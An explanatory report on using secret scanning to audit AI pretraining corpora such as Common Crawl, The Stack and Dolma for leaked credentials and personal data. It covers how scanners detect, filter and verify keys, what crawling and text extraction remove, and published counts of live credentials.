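# Secret scanning as a way to audit AI pretraining corpora for leaked credentials and personal data

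## What secret scanning does and why it is applied to training data

Secret scanning automatically searches text for credentials. A credential is a string that grants access to a service or account, such as a password, an access token, a private encryption key or an API key (the string one program presents to another when it asks for data). Software teams mostly run scanners over code repositories, the shared folders that hold their source code. Since 2025, researchers have also run them over the text used to train language models. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey counted 221,303 working credentials in the public datasets on Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open training data.

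### How credentials leak, and why deleting them does not help

A program that uses an outside service needs a credential for it, and the easiest place to put one is in the program itself. *Guide to secret scanning* (Robertson and Kosinski, 2026) describes two common ways that credentials end up in a repository. Developers write them straight into configuration files for convenience, or they accidentally commit the file that stores credentials on their machine, which saves it in the repository's permanent history. If the repository is public, the credential is public too, and Microsoft's *What is secret scanning?* explains that anyone who can read the repository can then use the service with the owner's privileges.

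GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28,649,024 new credentials in public commits on GitHub, the largest host of public code, during 2025. That is 34% more than in 2024, and up from about 11 million in 2021. The number is best taken as an order of magnitude, because GitGuardian sells a scanner and counted everything its software detected, whether or not it still worked.

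Deleting a file doesn't remove a leaked string from its repository, because Git, the system that manages these repositories, keeps every earlier version of every file. Rewriting the history can also leave copies behind. According to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, the string can survive in clones (copies on other people's machines), forks (copies under other accounts), cached pages and pull requests (proposals to merge a change). A rewrite can also draw attention to the string, since someone with an old clone can compare the two histories and see what the owner removed. GitHub advises owners to first revoke the credential at the service that issued it, so that every copy stops working at once. After that, cleaning the history may not be worth the trouble.

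Few developers follow this advice. For *Leaked and Still Live*, Truffle Security scanned all of GitLab and Bitbucket, two rivals of GitHub, in autumn 2025. The company found some 22,000 live credentials, meaning that the issuing service accepted each one when tested, and notified users and services. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. Most of the developers (63.7%) had not attempted any repair. The most common failed repair, in 33% of the repositories with a live credential, was to overwrite the string with a placeholder but leave the original in the history. Truffle Security sells scanning too, but this result is harder to inflate than a raw count because a test shows whether each key works.

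The company also planted decoy Amazon cloud credentials in one public repository on each site. Within an hour, there were 43 attempts to use the GitHub decoy and two to use the GitLab decoy. The Bitbucket decoy drew no attempts in 48 hours. One repository per site is thin evidence, but it suggests that the owner of a credential leaked on GitHub has only minutes to react.

Large organisations also leak credentials and leave them active. A repository containing credentials for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, went offline on 18 May 2026. An administrative key from it still worked two days later, according to *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported It Leaked*. That key was revoked on 21 May, but other tokens remained active after that.

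### The scanning sequence

Scanners usually read the text, match patterns, filter the results, verify what is left and then report it. In an invented example, a student named Mara writes a script that fetches forecasts from a weather service called Windle. Every Windle key starts with the same four characters, followed by 32 letters and digits. Mara pastes her key into a configuration file. In the instructions for other users, she writes a dummy key, the same four characters followed by 32 x's, to show where their own key should go. Then she publishes the repository. The next day she reconsiders and deletes the configuration file.

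The scanner begins by loading the text. GitHub's *Secret scanning* describes a search of the entire history on all branches (the parallel versions of a project), plus the comments, discussions and wiki pages around the code. The search therefore still covers what Mara deleted.

The scanner then runs detectors, each of which looks for one type of credential. Truffle Security's open-source scanner, TruffleHog, classifies more than 800 types. A Windle detector needs only a pattern of the four fixed characters followed by 32 letters or digits. It flags both Mara's key and the dummy. Each is a match, which is a string that a detector has flagged but nobody has yet confirmed.

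Filtering removes matches that are unlikely to be real. One common test uses entropy, which measures in bits per character how evenly a string uses its characters. A randomly generated key scores high, while a dummy key of 32 x's scores zero and is filtered out. However, Robertson and Kosinski warn that entropy checks often flag random test data and encrypted hashes in safe code because they look a lot like credentials.

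To verify the remaining match, the scanner sends Windle a harmless request, such as asking which account the key belongs to. Windle replies with Mara's account name, so the key is a live credential. This step distinguishes live credentials from strings that only look like them, but GitGuardian (2026) estimates that vendors provide no way to validate about 46% of critical credentials.

Finally, the leak has to be reported. GitHub shows some findings to the repository's owner as alerts and sends others directly to the service that issued the credential, which can revoke it. Once either the owner or the service cancels the credential, every copy of it stops working.

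### How developers build a pretraining corpus

A pretraining corpus is the body of text on which a language model first trains, before any tuning. Three names come up constantly in audits:

- Common Crawl is a foundation that regularly copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away; the release in Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) holds 2.14 billion pages.
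- The Stack is a series of open collections of source code from public repositories, and its third version draws on 224 million of them.
- Dolma is the open corpus of the Allen Institute for AI, a mixture of web pages, academic papers and code that the institute uses to train its Olmo models.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the current version, Dolma 3, and give the numbers at each stage. For the web part, they started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. They extracted the readable text from each page and discarded the markup, which matters for an audit because credentials can appear in either. They then filtered out spam, adult sites, pages of the wrong length, pages full of symbols and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication, the removal of repeated or near-repeated text, reduced this to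 9.7 billion. In the last stage, mixing, they decided how much of each source and topic to train the model on.

The last two stages, deduplication and mixing, do not remove leaked credentials. Deduplication always keeps one copy, and Ettinger and colleagues keep the most recent page from each group of near-identical web pages. During mixing, the team repeats its highest-rated web pages up to seven times. Its code grows from 137 billion tokens in the source pool to 409 billion in the final mix (tokens here are the word-pieces a model reads, not access tokens), so the average passage of code appears about three times. The team's tests also favoured web pages about software development, which is presumably where people paste credentials most often.

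Other builders follow roughly the same steps. For code, *UltraData-Code* (2026) lists the usual steps as language identification, licence screening, removal of generated or sensitive content, and deduplication. The Turkish corpus behind *MoganBert-TR* (2026) went through extraction, a language check, quality filters, masking of personal data, and deduplication. Builders differ more in whether they redact strings, either by deleting them or by replacing them with placeholders. The Stack v3 has a training edition with placeholders wherever software detected a key, password, name or email address. It also has a full edition with no placeholders, and Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* warns users that this edition may contain credentials and personal data.

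### What a corpus lacks that a repository has

Suppose a crawler copied Mara's repository on the one day it contained her key. The key is now in a corpus, and the scanner has to search a different kind of text.

A pretraining corpus is far larger than a typical code repository. If a detector raises one false match per million documents, the web part of Dolma 3 yields about 9,700 that a person or program must sort out. The text is also more varied. The training edition of The Stack v3 spans 713 programming and markup languages, and Dolma 3 adds scanned and converted PDFs and papers in LaTeX, the typesetting code mathematicians use. Most of the Dolma 3 mix isn't code. Web pages make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6%, and code from GitHub 6.89%.

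People paste credentials into ordinary writing. When GitHub cleaned up its own systems, its staff found them in support tickets, bug reports, incident notes and wiki pages, and GitGuardian traces about 28% of incidents to collaboration and productivity tools. But those are mostly internal documents, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens on the open web.

The commit history is gone as well. For The Stack v3, the crawler of Hugging Face took one snapshot of each repository's main branch and nothing earlier. This cuts both ways. A credential that its owner had overwritten before the crawl is absent, and since overwriting is the most common attempted repair in Truffle Security's sample, a scan of the snapshot should find fewer credentials than a scan of the same repositories on GitHub. A credential that was there on the day of the crawl, though, stays in that snapshot whatever the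 owner does later. The auditor also loses the authors, dates and messages attached to each change, which Robertson and Kosinski recommend as clues to whether a credential is outdated. (The dataset does record each repository's name and the exact version, so an auditor can go back and look, provided the repository still exists.)

Reporting loses the most effectiveness when secret scanning is applied to training data. An alert on GitHub reaches somebody who controls the repository. The publisher of a corpus usually doesn't know the owner of a leaked key, cannot revoke the key, and may have no address for the owner.

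Deleting a file from GitHub does not remove the copies already in archives and training datasets. The Stack v2 draws mainly on the Software Heritage archive of public code, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models. Stack-Edu is a selection from The Stack v2, and Dolma 3 takes its code from Stack-Edu.

### Three purposes of an audit

People audit training data for different reasons, which are easy to confuse because the same scanner can serve all of them. For example, Mara's configuration file might also have had her phone number in a comment.

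One purpose of scanning is to protect the credential's owner. The auditor needs to know whether the key is live and which service issued it. The number of copies hardly matters, because once Windle cancels the key, every copy stops working and Mara's account is safe, even if the string stays in a hundred datasets. A years-old crawl can still contain many working keys. GitGuardian found that 64% of the credentials that were valid in 2022 had still not been revoked in 2026.

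Auditing for personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person, requires different evidence from auditing for credentials. There is no issuing service to check with, so the auditor has to judge whether a phone number is real, whether the text links it to a particular person, and whether that person meant to publish it. Nobody can revoke a home address or a medical history, so the only remedy is to remove every copy from the corpus.

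An audit can also help developers decide what to train a model on. BigCode, the open collaboration that created The Stack, redacted its training data because a model might reproduce private tokens or passwords. Redacting before training is important because removing specific information from a trained model is still an unsolved problem, according to The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice. Whether a key is live matters much less for this purpose, because a model trained on thousands of dead keys in configuration files may still learn that keys go there. How often a passage recurs in the final training mix and what sort of document it comes from matter more.

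Ettinger and colleagues found that they could not judge personal data in their PDFs without knowing the type of document. A conference paper and a bank statement may contain the same name and employer, so a detector that checks only those strings cannot distinguish the two. The researchers kept only types of document intended for the public, such as conference papers, and dropped others, such as bank statements. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs that reached it.

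A count of live credentials is therefore good evidence of danger to account holders, but not of whether a corpus is fit for training. Auditors nonetheless use the same tools in every case, and those tools were developed for code repositories. Some of their steps need only the string itself, while others rely on a well-formatted file, a commit history or an owner who answers email. The question is which of these steps still work on web-scale training text.

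## Which version of the text is scanned

A web page exists in several versions. A browser assembles the page from many files. A crawler saves only some of those files, an extraction program keeps only the readable part of them, and the dataset's publisher packs that part into compressed files. Credentials can be lost at every step, so a count from one version is a poor estimate of the count in the next.

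Suppose Mara, the student with the weather key, builds a web page with the local forecast and pastes her Windle key into it three times. The first copy is in a separate script file, which the browser downloads to draw the weather map. The second is in a short script inside the page's HTML, the marked-up text that the server sends first. The third is in a tutorial further down the page, in a code sample that visitors can read.

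### The page in a browser

A browser loads all three copies. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched this fullest version of the web. They used September 2025 data from the HTTP Archive, which records complete page loads of the sites Chrome users visit most, including the scripts, style sheets and data files each page requests. They kept only the landing pages, which left about 10 million sites.

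The team first ran TruffleHog offline, flagging strings without testing them, and used their own software to trace each match to the file it came from. The team then picked 14 services whose keys can be used to do serious damage, such as cloud platforms and payment companies. After checking that TruffleHog's tests for these services were harmless, they reran the scan with verification on and confirmed 1,748 live credentials.

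JavaScript files accounted for 84% of the exposures, HTML files for 8%, and JSON files for 7%. One live GitHub token was in a style sheet. Only 478 cases, about 5%, were in the first HTML response, which is all a browser has before it runs any scripts.

Bundles, the large files into which a build tool packs a site's scripts before publication, contained 62% of the exposures in JavaScript. Developers can easily miss a key there. Mara's source code may contain only a variable name, while the key stays in a settings file on her machine. When the build tool produces the public file, it replaces the name with the key. A scan of her repository would find nothing, but anyone who visits her site can read the key. Forty of the site owners the team notified explained how their leak had happened, and eight described a bundling problem.

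These shares describe the landing pages of popular sites. People paste code for others to read in tutorials, forum threads and documentation, which are rarely landing pages. The share of exposures in plain HTML is therefore probably higher than 8% on the web as a whole.

### The raw crawl

Common Crawl saves much less than the HTTP Archive. In *commoncrawl vs archive.org etc* (Shawn, 2019), the Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel said that it archives only the HTML, without the images, videos, scripts and style sheets that a page depends on. That answer is old, but the contents of recent crawls fit it. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* reports that the April 2026 crawl is about 90% HTML, with tens of millions of PDFs and smaller numbers of feeds, plain text files and calendars.

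The raw crawl therefore contains the two copies of Mara's key that are in the HTML, but not the one in the separate script file.

Some of the HTML is missing too. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the crawler takes a random selection of a site's pages, rarely all of them. Until March 2025 it also cut off pages at 1 MiB, about a million characters, and the limit is now 5 MiB. If Mara's tutorial came at the end of a very long page, the crawler could have cut it off.

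Common Crawl publishes each crawl in three formats. WARC files hold the servers' raw responses, including all markup and inline scripts. WAT files hold metadata, such as response headers and links. WET files hold plain text, which Common Crawl describes as the body text of each page without any HTML code. Common Crawl's *December 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2024) lists 80.92 TiB of compressed WARC files and 7.37 TiB of compressed WET files. Its *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) lists 79.09 TiB and 6.48 TiB. In both months, the plain text was less than a tenth the size of the raw crawl, so it matters a great deal which of the two an auditor scans.

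### The December 2024 scan

Truffle Security scanned the raw version. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that the company ran TruffleHog over Common Crawl's whole December 2024 crawl, its largest scan up to then. The article gives the size as 400 terabytes of compressed data from 2.67 billion web pages, but Common Crawl reports 2.64 billion pages and 394 TiB of uncompressed data.

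The crawl came in 90,000 WARC files. Twenty servers, each with 16 processors and 32 GB of memory, took files from a shared queue. Each server downloaded a file, decompressed it, split it into records, ran TruffleHog on them and saved the results in a database. TruffleHog reported only credentials that passed verification.

Truffle Security wanted to scan only the web servers' responses, because the crawler's requests and notes should not contain credentials. It dropped the plan because extracting the responses took longer than scanning everything. Reading each file as one continuous stream was also slower than splitting it first. Running the scanning servers in Amazon's cloud, where Common Crawl keeps its archive, made downloads five to six times faster.

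The scan found 11,908 live credentials of 219 types. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. (Some press reports give 2.76 billion, which is more pages than the whole crawl contains.) Sixty-three percent of the credentials were on more than one page. One key, for a service that rates neighbourhood walkability, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Some software firms had used the same key on many clients' sites.

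Because of this repetition, the average key appeared on more than 230 pages. The page count therefore depends heavily on how often sites reuse a template and is a poor measure of how many accounts are at risk. However, a model could memorise a string that occurs 57,029 times, unless deduplication removes most of the copies.

Keys for Mailchimp, an email marketing service, were the most commonly leaked, at nearly 1,500. Developers had written them into HTML forms and JavaScript snippets instead of keeping them on the server. One page contained 17 live Slack webhooks, which are addresses that let a program post into a company's chat channels. The page's live chat used them to send each visitor's message to one of 17 channels, depending on the topic.

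Demir and colleagues argue that Truffle Security's scan missed most exposures, because the first HTML response doesn't include what a page loads later. They also argue that it probably overstated the danger, because Truffle Security did not separate sensitive keys from keys that are safe to publish. Both points seem right to me, but the raw crawl is much broader than their sample. It covers 38.3 million domains to their 9.3 million, and includes inner pages as well as landing pages. Demir and colleagues confirmed 124 live Mailchimp keys, less than a tenth of Truffle Security's number. Part of that gap may exist because Truffle Security had helped vendors cancel several thousand keys before Demir's team collected its data.

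### What text extraction removes

According to Leon's title, the keys are in DeepSeek's training data. Truffle Security never examined that data, and Leon acknowledges that the company had no access to proprietary datasets. The title's claim depends on the assumption that DeepSeek trains its models on Common Crawl.

Even if it does, this crawl came too late. Common Crawl released it on 18 December 2024, only eight days before DeepSeek released V3, the base of its main models when Leon wrote. But the same keys could have been in earlier crawls. Demir and colleagues traced the live credentials they found back through older records, and those credentials had been public for 12 months on average.

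The larger problem is that developers seldom train on raw HTML. They first run an extractor, which is designed to keep the text a visitor would read and therefore drops scripts. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes MinerU-HTML, an extractor built around a small language model. It removes script tags before the page reaches the model, because scripts rarely contribute to the main content. A key in a hidden form field is usually lost too, because it is part of a tag and extractors discard the tags.

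Many of the keys that Truffle Security found were in these places. The scan shows that the raw material for training contains thousands of live credentials, but not that any model was trained on them. Of Mara's two remaining copies, the one in the inline script disappears here. The one in the tutorial's code sample has a good chance of surviving, depending on the extractor.

*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) lists the extractors used for the best-known open corpora and compares three of them on pages with code. The table combines these findings with the extractor that Ettinger and colleagues chose for Dolma 3.

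| Corpus | Source of the text | Code samples on the page |
|---|---|---|
| C4, RedPajama, the first Dolma | Common Crawl's WET files | Not part of the comparison |
| RefinedWeb, FineWeb | Trafilatura | Keeps some, but loses line breaks and indentation |
| DCLM-Baseline, Dolma 3 | Resiliparse | Keeps some, with better formatting |
| Nemotron-CC | jusText | Often drops them |

The differences follow from how the programs work. jusText cuts a page into blocks and judges each one by its length, its links and how many common words such as "the" and "of" it contains. Code has few of those words, so jusText tends to take it for clutter. Trafilatura uses broader rules that also aim to keep lists, tables and comments. Resiliparse applies simple rules about tags and is built for speed. (Ettinger and colleagues write that they ran Resiliparse on WET files, which is probably a slip for WARC files, since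 WET files have no HTML left to extract from.)

Many developers no longer train on WET files, though auditors may be drawn to them because they are small and ready to scan. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), models trained on WET text scored 40.57% across a set of benchmarks, while models trained on the output of the three extractors scored between 44.02% and 44.74%. *FLUX* (2026) also starts from WARC files, to keep control over extraction. It uses a fourth extractor, Apex, because Apex yielded nearly as much text as Resiliparse in less time. A scan of WET files therefore covers different text from what these newer models were trained on.

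Nobody seems to have published a scan of the same pages before and after extraction, which would show how many credentials survive. The nearest substitute is a test of how accurately extractors reproduce code. Ma and colleagues compared the code blocks in each extractor's output with the correct version on 7,887 annotated web pages, using a scale where 1 means identical. Trafilatura scored 0.13, and their own extractor, MinerU-HTML, scored 0.91. Trafilatura's low score suggests that it loses or damages most code. But the score isn't a survival rate for keys, because it also falls when indentation is lost, which wouldn't damage a key.

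Ayrey reports live keys in Dolma 3, though some of them also occur in The Stack and so may have come from code files instead of web pages. A cleaner test would take fairly little compute, because Truffle Security already knows which 2.76 million pages contained live keys. It could run each extractor over just those pages and count the keys that remain.

The scan result for one extractor's output would not hold for another's. When Li and colleagues ran the same filters on the output of three extractors, only 39% of the surviving pages survived with more than one extractor. A page with Mara's tutorial might be in a corpus built with Resiliparse but not in one built with Trafilatura, even if both corpora came from the same crawl. Filtering then removes most of what extraction leaves, as it did for Dolma 3.

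Future corpora may well contain more credentials, because developers have good reasons to keep more text. Li and colleagues got up to 71% more training text by combining the pages from all three extractors, without lowering benchmark scores. Models trained on code pages from jusText scored up to 3.6 percentage points lower on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, than models trained on the same pages from the other extractors. Extractors that preserve code better would also preserve the keys in it, and Li and colleagues warn that they may capture more personal information too.

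### File formats and encodings

Once Mara's tutorial has passed the extractor and the filters, the developer packs it into a dataset file with millions of other documents. *Infini-News* (2026), a collection of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, is a typical case. Its developers ran Trafilatura on the WARC files and saved the results as JSONL, a text format with one record per line. Each record holds the cleaned text, title, date, web address and some added metadata. The collection is roughly a hundredth the size of the raw files.

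Some programs put a key into the web address itself, so the key can reach the dataset through the address field even if the extractor removed it from the page text. An auditor who scans only the text field would miss it. The exposure matters to the key's owner in any case, but it affects the model only if the developer trains on addresses.

Many datasets use Parquet, a format that stores each field of a table separately and usually compresses it. A scanner that searches the bytes of a compressed Parquet file won't find Mara's key, because the key's characters no longer appear there in sequence. The scan still finishes without an error, so the file looks clean. Before scanning Hugging Face, Ayrey's team converted Parquet, Arrow (a related format), JSONL and archive files into plain text.

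JSONL is already text, but it can still change a string because it writes each line break as a backslash followed by the letter n. A private encryption key, which normally runs over many lines, becomes one long line. A detector that requires real line breaks will miss the key unless the auditor decodes the record first.

Web developers introduce encodings of their own. Demir and colleagues found 67% of the exposed credentials in plain form, 18% in escaped Unicode and 15% in Base64. Escaped Unicode replaces each character with a numeric code, so a three-letter word takes up 18 characters. Base64 rewrites data using an alphabet of 64 characters. Anyone can easily reverse either encoding, so neither protects the credentials, but a scanner that searches only for the plain string would have missed a third of them.

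The true share of disguised keys is probably higher, because the team's software detected only these three forms. It could not find keys that a site encrypts, or sends in fragments and joins in the browser. One developer told the team that the company had disguised its keys to stop scanning tools from flagging them. Its older code used Base64, and its newer code scrambled the string with a custom method.

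Most of these disguises occur in scripts, so extraction removes many of them along with the scripts. The disguises matter most for scans of rendered pages, raw crawls and code datasets.

Scanners can also miss credentials in large files. A dataset file can be larger than a computer's memory, so scanners read such files in chunks. If a chunk ends in the middle of Mara's key, neither half matches the detector's pattern. The usual remedy is to overlap consecutive chunks by more than the length of the longest credential. Splitting the file between documents, as Truffle Security did with its WARC records, also works as long as the scanner doesn't then split a long document without an overlap.

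Just before training, developers often convert the whole corpus into tokens and save it in large files called shards. A shard contains only numbers, each standing for a word-piece. Mara's key might become 20 numbers, which no text detector would recognise. To scan a shard, the auditor needs the tokeniser, the program that converted the text, to turn the numbers back into text. Developers also tend to join documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of equal length, which can split a key between two training examples. Shards are the version closest to what the model is trained on, but auditors can rarely get them because few developers publish them.

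Some credentials have two parts, which dataset processing can separate even if it preserves every character. An Amazon cloud credential has an identifier, which works like a user name, and a longer secret part, which works like a password. TruffleHog needs both to test whether the credential is live. A developer may keep the two parts in adjacent files in a repository. A code dataset usually stores each file as a separate record and may shuffle the records, so the parts can end up in different shards. Deduplication or a quality filter may also delete one of them.

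A scan that reports only live credentials then finds nothing, although someone who knows which repository the files came from could rejoin the halves. With The Stack v3, an auditor could use the recorded repository names to regroup the files before scanning. Merging unrelated documents into one long text may instead cause the scanner to pair an identifier with someone else's password and test a combination that never existed.

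## Matching credentials that have a known format

Many services issue credentials in a fixed format, such as Windle's four starting characters followed by 32 letters and digits. A detector can search for such a format directly, without judging how random a string looks, so these credentials are the easiest to find in any text. But while some formats are unmistakable, others look the same as millions of harmless strings on the web.

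### The keyword search

A detector specifies its credential format with a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings, such as all strings consisting of AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits. Testing about 800 regular expressions against every page of a crawl would take far too long, so TruffleHog first runs a faster search for keywords, short strings that usually accompany a given type of credential. One keyword for Amazon is AKIA, which begins many of its key IDs.

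In *Under the Hood*, Dutta (2025) explains how TruffleHog uses Aho-Corasick, an algorithm from 1975, to search for the keywords of all its detectors at once. The program merges the keywords into a tree in which each step adds one letter. When the next letter in the text doesn't continue the current keyword, the program follows a link to the longest other start of a keyword that matches the letters just read, so it never goes back in the text. Suppose the keywords are "she", "he" and "hers", and the text is "ushers". After the e, the program has found both "she" and "he". No keyword continues "she" with an r, so the program follows the link to "he" and finds "hers" after reading the r and s.

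Once the program has built the tree, extra keywords hardly slow it down. Earlier versions of TruffleHog searched each chunk for one keyword after another. When Truffle Security switched to a single pass, the time to scan GitLab's large code repository on one thread fell from 630 seconds to 176. This saving matters even more for a crawl of several hundred terabytes.

### Prefix, alphabet, length and boundary

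When TruffleHog finds a keyword, it passes the surrounding text to the right detector, which applies a regular expression that usually specifies a prefix, an alphabet and a length. Gitleaks, another open-source scanner, uses the same design. In Debian's *github.go*, its rule for one type of GitHub token uses the prefix as the keyword and then requires 36 letters or digits.

If a service doesn't document its credential format, someone has to infer it from examples. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, picked about 50 well-known services whose keys could do damage if leaked. They created ten sets of credentials with each service and looked for a common structure. Eleven platforms had a structure distinctive enough to search for. The team left out passwords, which can be almost any string.

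Their expressions also had a boundary rule that allowed no letter, digit or underscore directly before or after the match. Without this rule, a detector can mistake part of a long run of characters, such as an image stored as text, for a key. Semgrep's *Secrets Story* describes this kind of rule as a common way to reduce false matches.

In a dataset file, however, the boundary rule can make the scanner miss real keys. If Mara's key starts a new line in a JSONL record, the n of the encoded line break comes directly before it, and the scanner rejects the match. A space before the key in a web address causes the same problem, because browsers write the space as %20, which puts a zero directly before the key. Decoding the text before the scan avoids both errors. TruffleHog's Amazon detector, documented in pkg.go.dev's *aws* (2026), itself decodes only the web-address codes for +, / and =.

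### Pairing the two parts of a credential

An Amazon key ID is easy to recognise, but the secret that goes with it is not, because it is 40 Base64 characters with no prefix. TruffleHog's expression accepts any run of exactly 40 such characters. Used alone, it would flag a vast number of unrelated strings, so the scanner needs the ID to locate the secret.

Some strings near an ID fit the pattern but are not keys. For example, Git labels each version of a project with a hash, a 40-character fingerprint computed from the contents. TruffleHog ignores strings that look like these hashes unless Amazon accepts them when paired with the ID. This rule discards almost no real keys, because a hash contains only the digits and the letters a to f. Those are 16 of the 64 characters in Base64, and a random Amazon key would contain only those 16 about once in 10^24 times.

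Developers tend to keep the two parts of a credential close together. Meli and colleagues searched the five lines before and after each partial credential. In files recently uploaded to GitHub, they found a matching part at least 80% of the time for every type they tested, and somewhat less often in an older snapshot. GitHub pairs an ID with its matching part anywhere in the same file.

On a web page, the right distance is harder to choose. A long forum thread might contain three key IDs and 50 strings of 40 characters, which makes 150 combinations to test. A narrow window reduces that number but misses pairs where a user posts the ID in one message and the secret in the next. Pairing still works outside repositories. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports 64,024 different verified pairs from public sources including Docker images, Hugging Face datasets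 and Git histories.

*Research Uncovers AWS Account Numbers Hidden in Access Keys* (Leon, 2024) explains that Amazon encodes the account number in the access key ID, and that TruffleHog can decode it even for a revoked key. An auditor can therefore identify the account a key belonged to when dataset processing has separated the ID from its secret key.

### Checksums in GitHub's tokens

Until 2021, many GitHub tokens were strings of 40 hexadecimal characters (digits and the letters a to f), a format that GitHub acknowledges made them indistinguishable from hashes. GitHub's first scanner searched newly uploaded code for these strings (GitHub, 2018). GitHub could then look up each match in its own records, which an outside auditor can't do.

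The new format came into general use in March 2021, as GitHub's *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021) announced. A token now starts with three letters for the company and token type, followed by an underscore, 30 random characters and a six-character checksum. It is still 40 characters long, but each random character is one of 62 possibilities instead of 16, so the 30 random characters are harder to guess than the old token's 40. GitHub expected the prefix alone to bring false matches down to 0.5%.

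A checksum is a short value computed from the rest of the string. GitHub uses a standard algorithm, CRC32, to turn the random part of a token into a number, then writes that number as six letters or digits. The scanner repeats the calculation and compares the results. docs.rs' *keyhog-scanner 0.5.37* includes code that does this for GitHub tokens without contacting GitHub. There are about 57 billion possible six-character combinations, and only one fits any given random part, so a string that only resembles a token, such as a dummy typed by hand, almost never passes.

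Checksums are especially useful for old corpora because they work even if the token expired years ago. A valid checksum doesn't prove that GitHub issued the token, since CRC32 is public and anyone can compute a valid checksum for a fake token. npm, the main JavaScript package registry, adopted the same design a few months later (GitHub, 2021).

Credential formats keep changing, so detectors need updates. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that tokens for apps that connect to its service would grow from 40 characters to about 520, with the exact length varying. The old regular expression may miss the new tokens because it requires 36 letters or digits after the prefix, and the new tokens have an underscore after the app's number. GitHub (2026) later recommended a looser expression that matches both versions. Outsiders cannot check the signature in the new tokens, so a scanner has no offline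 test for them comparable to the checksum.

An auditor of a corpus like Dolma 3, which combines many crawls, needs patterns for every credential format that was in use while the crawler was collecting. The latest patterns might be enough for a single new repository.

### The first large measurement

Meli and colleagues were the first to measure leaks across GitHub on a large scale. They looked for 15 types of API key and four types of private encryption key. From 31 October 2017 to 20 April 2018, they queried GitHub's search engine every half hour for strings such as "api_key" and "AKIA". They also scanned a 4 April 2018 snapshot of openly licensed repositories.

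The searches returned 4.4 million files from 681,784 repositories, and 307,461 of those files contained a match. The snapshot had 2.3 billion files, and 100,179 of them contained a match, or about one in 23,000. The snapshot is the better guide to a training corpus because its files were not selected for words that suggest a credential.

The team then applied three filters. The first removed strings whose entropy was unusual for their type. The second removed strings containing any of 2,298 English words of five or more letters, and the third removed strings with runs of four repeated or consecutive characters, such as AAAA or ABCD. The run XXXX was the most common reason for rejection, and "example" was the most common word, so the filters mainly caught dummy credentials like the one in Mara's instructions.

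About 99% of the distinct strings in both sources passed the filters. After Meli and colleagues merged the two sets, 201,642 credentials remained, and Google API keys were the most common type. They call the 99% precision, but they never tested a credential against its service, so the figure only measures how often strings that matched the regular expressions also passed the filters.

RSA keys, a common type of private key, allowed an independent check because software can determine whether such a key is well formed. Of 25,437 RSA keys from the searches, 67 were malformed. The filters did more harm than good on these keys, catching 17 of the malformed ones but wrongly rejecting 452 good ones. A private key is long, so it probably contains a short word or run by chance more often than an API key does.

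A manual review gives stronger evidence. Two of the researchers looked at 240 unfiltered matches in context, half of them Amazon key IDs and half RSA keys, and a third settled their disagreements. Only four were not keys. From this sample, the team estimated that 94% of the API keys but only 76% of the private keys were sensitive. The rate is lower for private keys because developers often publish harmless ones for tests. A few test keys can also recur very often, and the most common 0.1% of RSA keys accounted for nearly half of all occurrences.

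The team also ran the version of TruffleHog available at the time on the credentials they had found. It detected 25% of those from the searches and 29% from the snapshot, because its regular expressions were few and weak. An early scan that found nothing is therefore poor evidence that a dataset was clean.

### Matches by chance

A long random text will eventually contain a string that fits any given pattern. Base64 is the best case to work out, because web pages use it to store images and fonts as text, and every position holds one of 64 characters with roughly equal probability. At a given position, the probability that an Amazon key ID starts by accident is

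(1/64)^4 × (36/64)^16 ≈ 6 × 10^-12.

The first factor is the probability of the four letters AKIA, and the second is the probability that the next 16 characters are all capitals or digits. 100 TB of Base64, which is 10^14 characters, would contain about 600 accidental matches.

The boundary rule removes nearly all of them. Only two Base64 characters, + and /, are neither letters nor digits, so the chance of a match having one on each side is (2/64)^2, or 1 in 1,024. That leaves an expected 0.6 matches. Amazon's IDs use only 32 of the 36 characters the expression allows, and limiting it to those would by itself cut the original 600 to about 90.

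Mara's Windle key would produce far more accidental matches, although it is longer. Its 32 remaining characters can be any letter or digit, which covers 62 of the 64 characters in Base64, so they exclude very little. The same 100 TB would contain about 2.2 million accidental matches, or about 2,100 after the boundary rule. If Windle used the last six characters for a checksum like GitHub's, the expected number would fall far below one, even without the boundary rule. GitHub's underscore is a simpler protection, since ordinary Base64 has no underscore and cannot produce the prefix.

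These figures overstate the problem for most corpora. Most of a raw crawl is presumably not Base64, and extraction removes the embedded images and fonts.

GitHub's old tokens are strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, and the web is full of other strings that programs produce in this format. SHA-1, the algorithm that Git traditionally uses for its hashes, always yields 40 hexadecimal characters, so a bare pattern for the old tokens matches every SHA-1 hash on every page. The same calculation doesn't account for these matches because it covers only random text. It would rank the old format as the safest of all, since 40 hexadecimal characters in a row would occur at a given position of random Base64 with a probability of about 10^-24, and 100 TB would almost certainly contain none.

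### Matches on real web pages

Demir and colleagues show how large this effect is. Their 1,748 live credentials came from about 2 million matches, a share of 0.09%.

| Service | Matches | Live credentials | Share live |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Telegram | 219 | 186 | 85% |
| Slack | 130 | 66 | 51% |
| Stripe | 654 | 277 | 42% |
| SendGrid | 255 | 100 | 39% |
| Twilio | 295 | 99 | 34% |
| Bitly | 207 | 57 | 28% |
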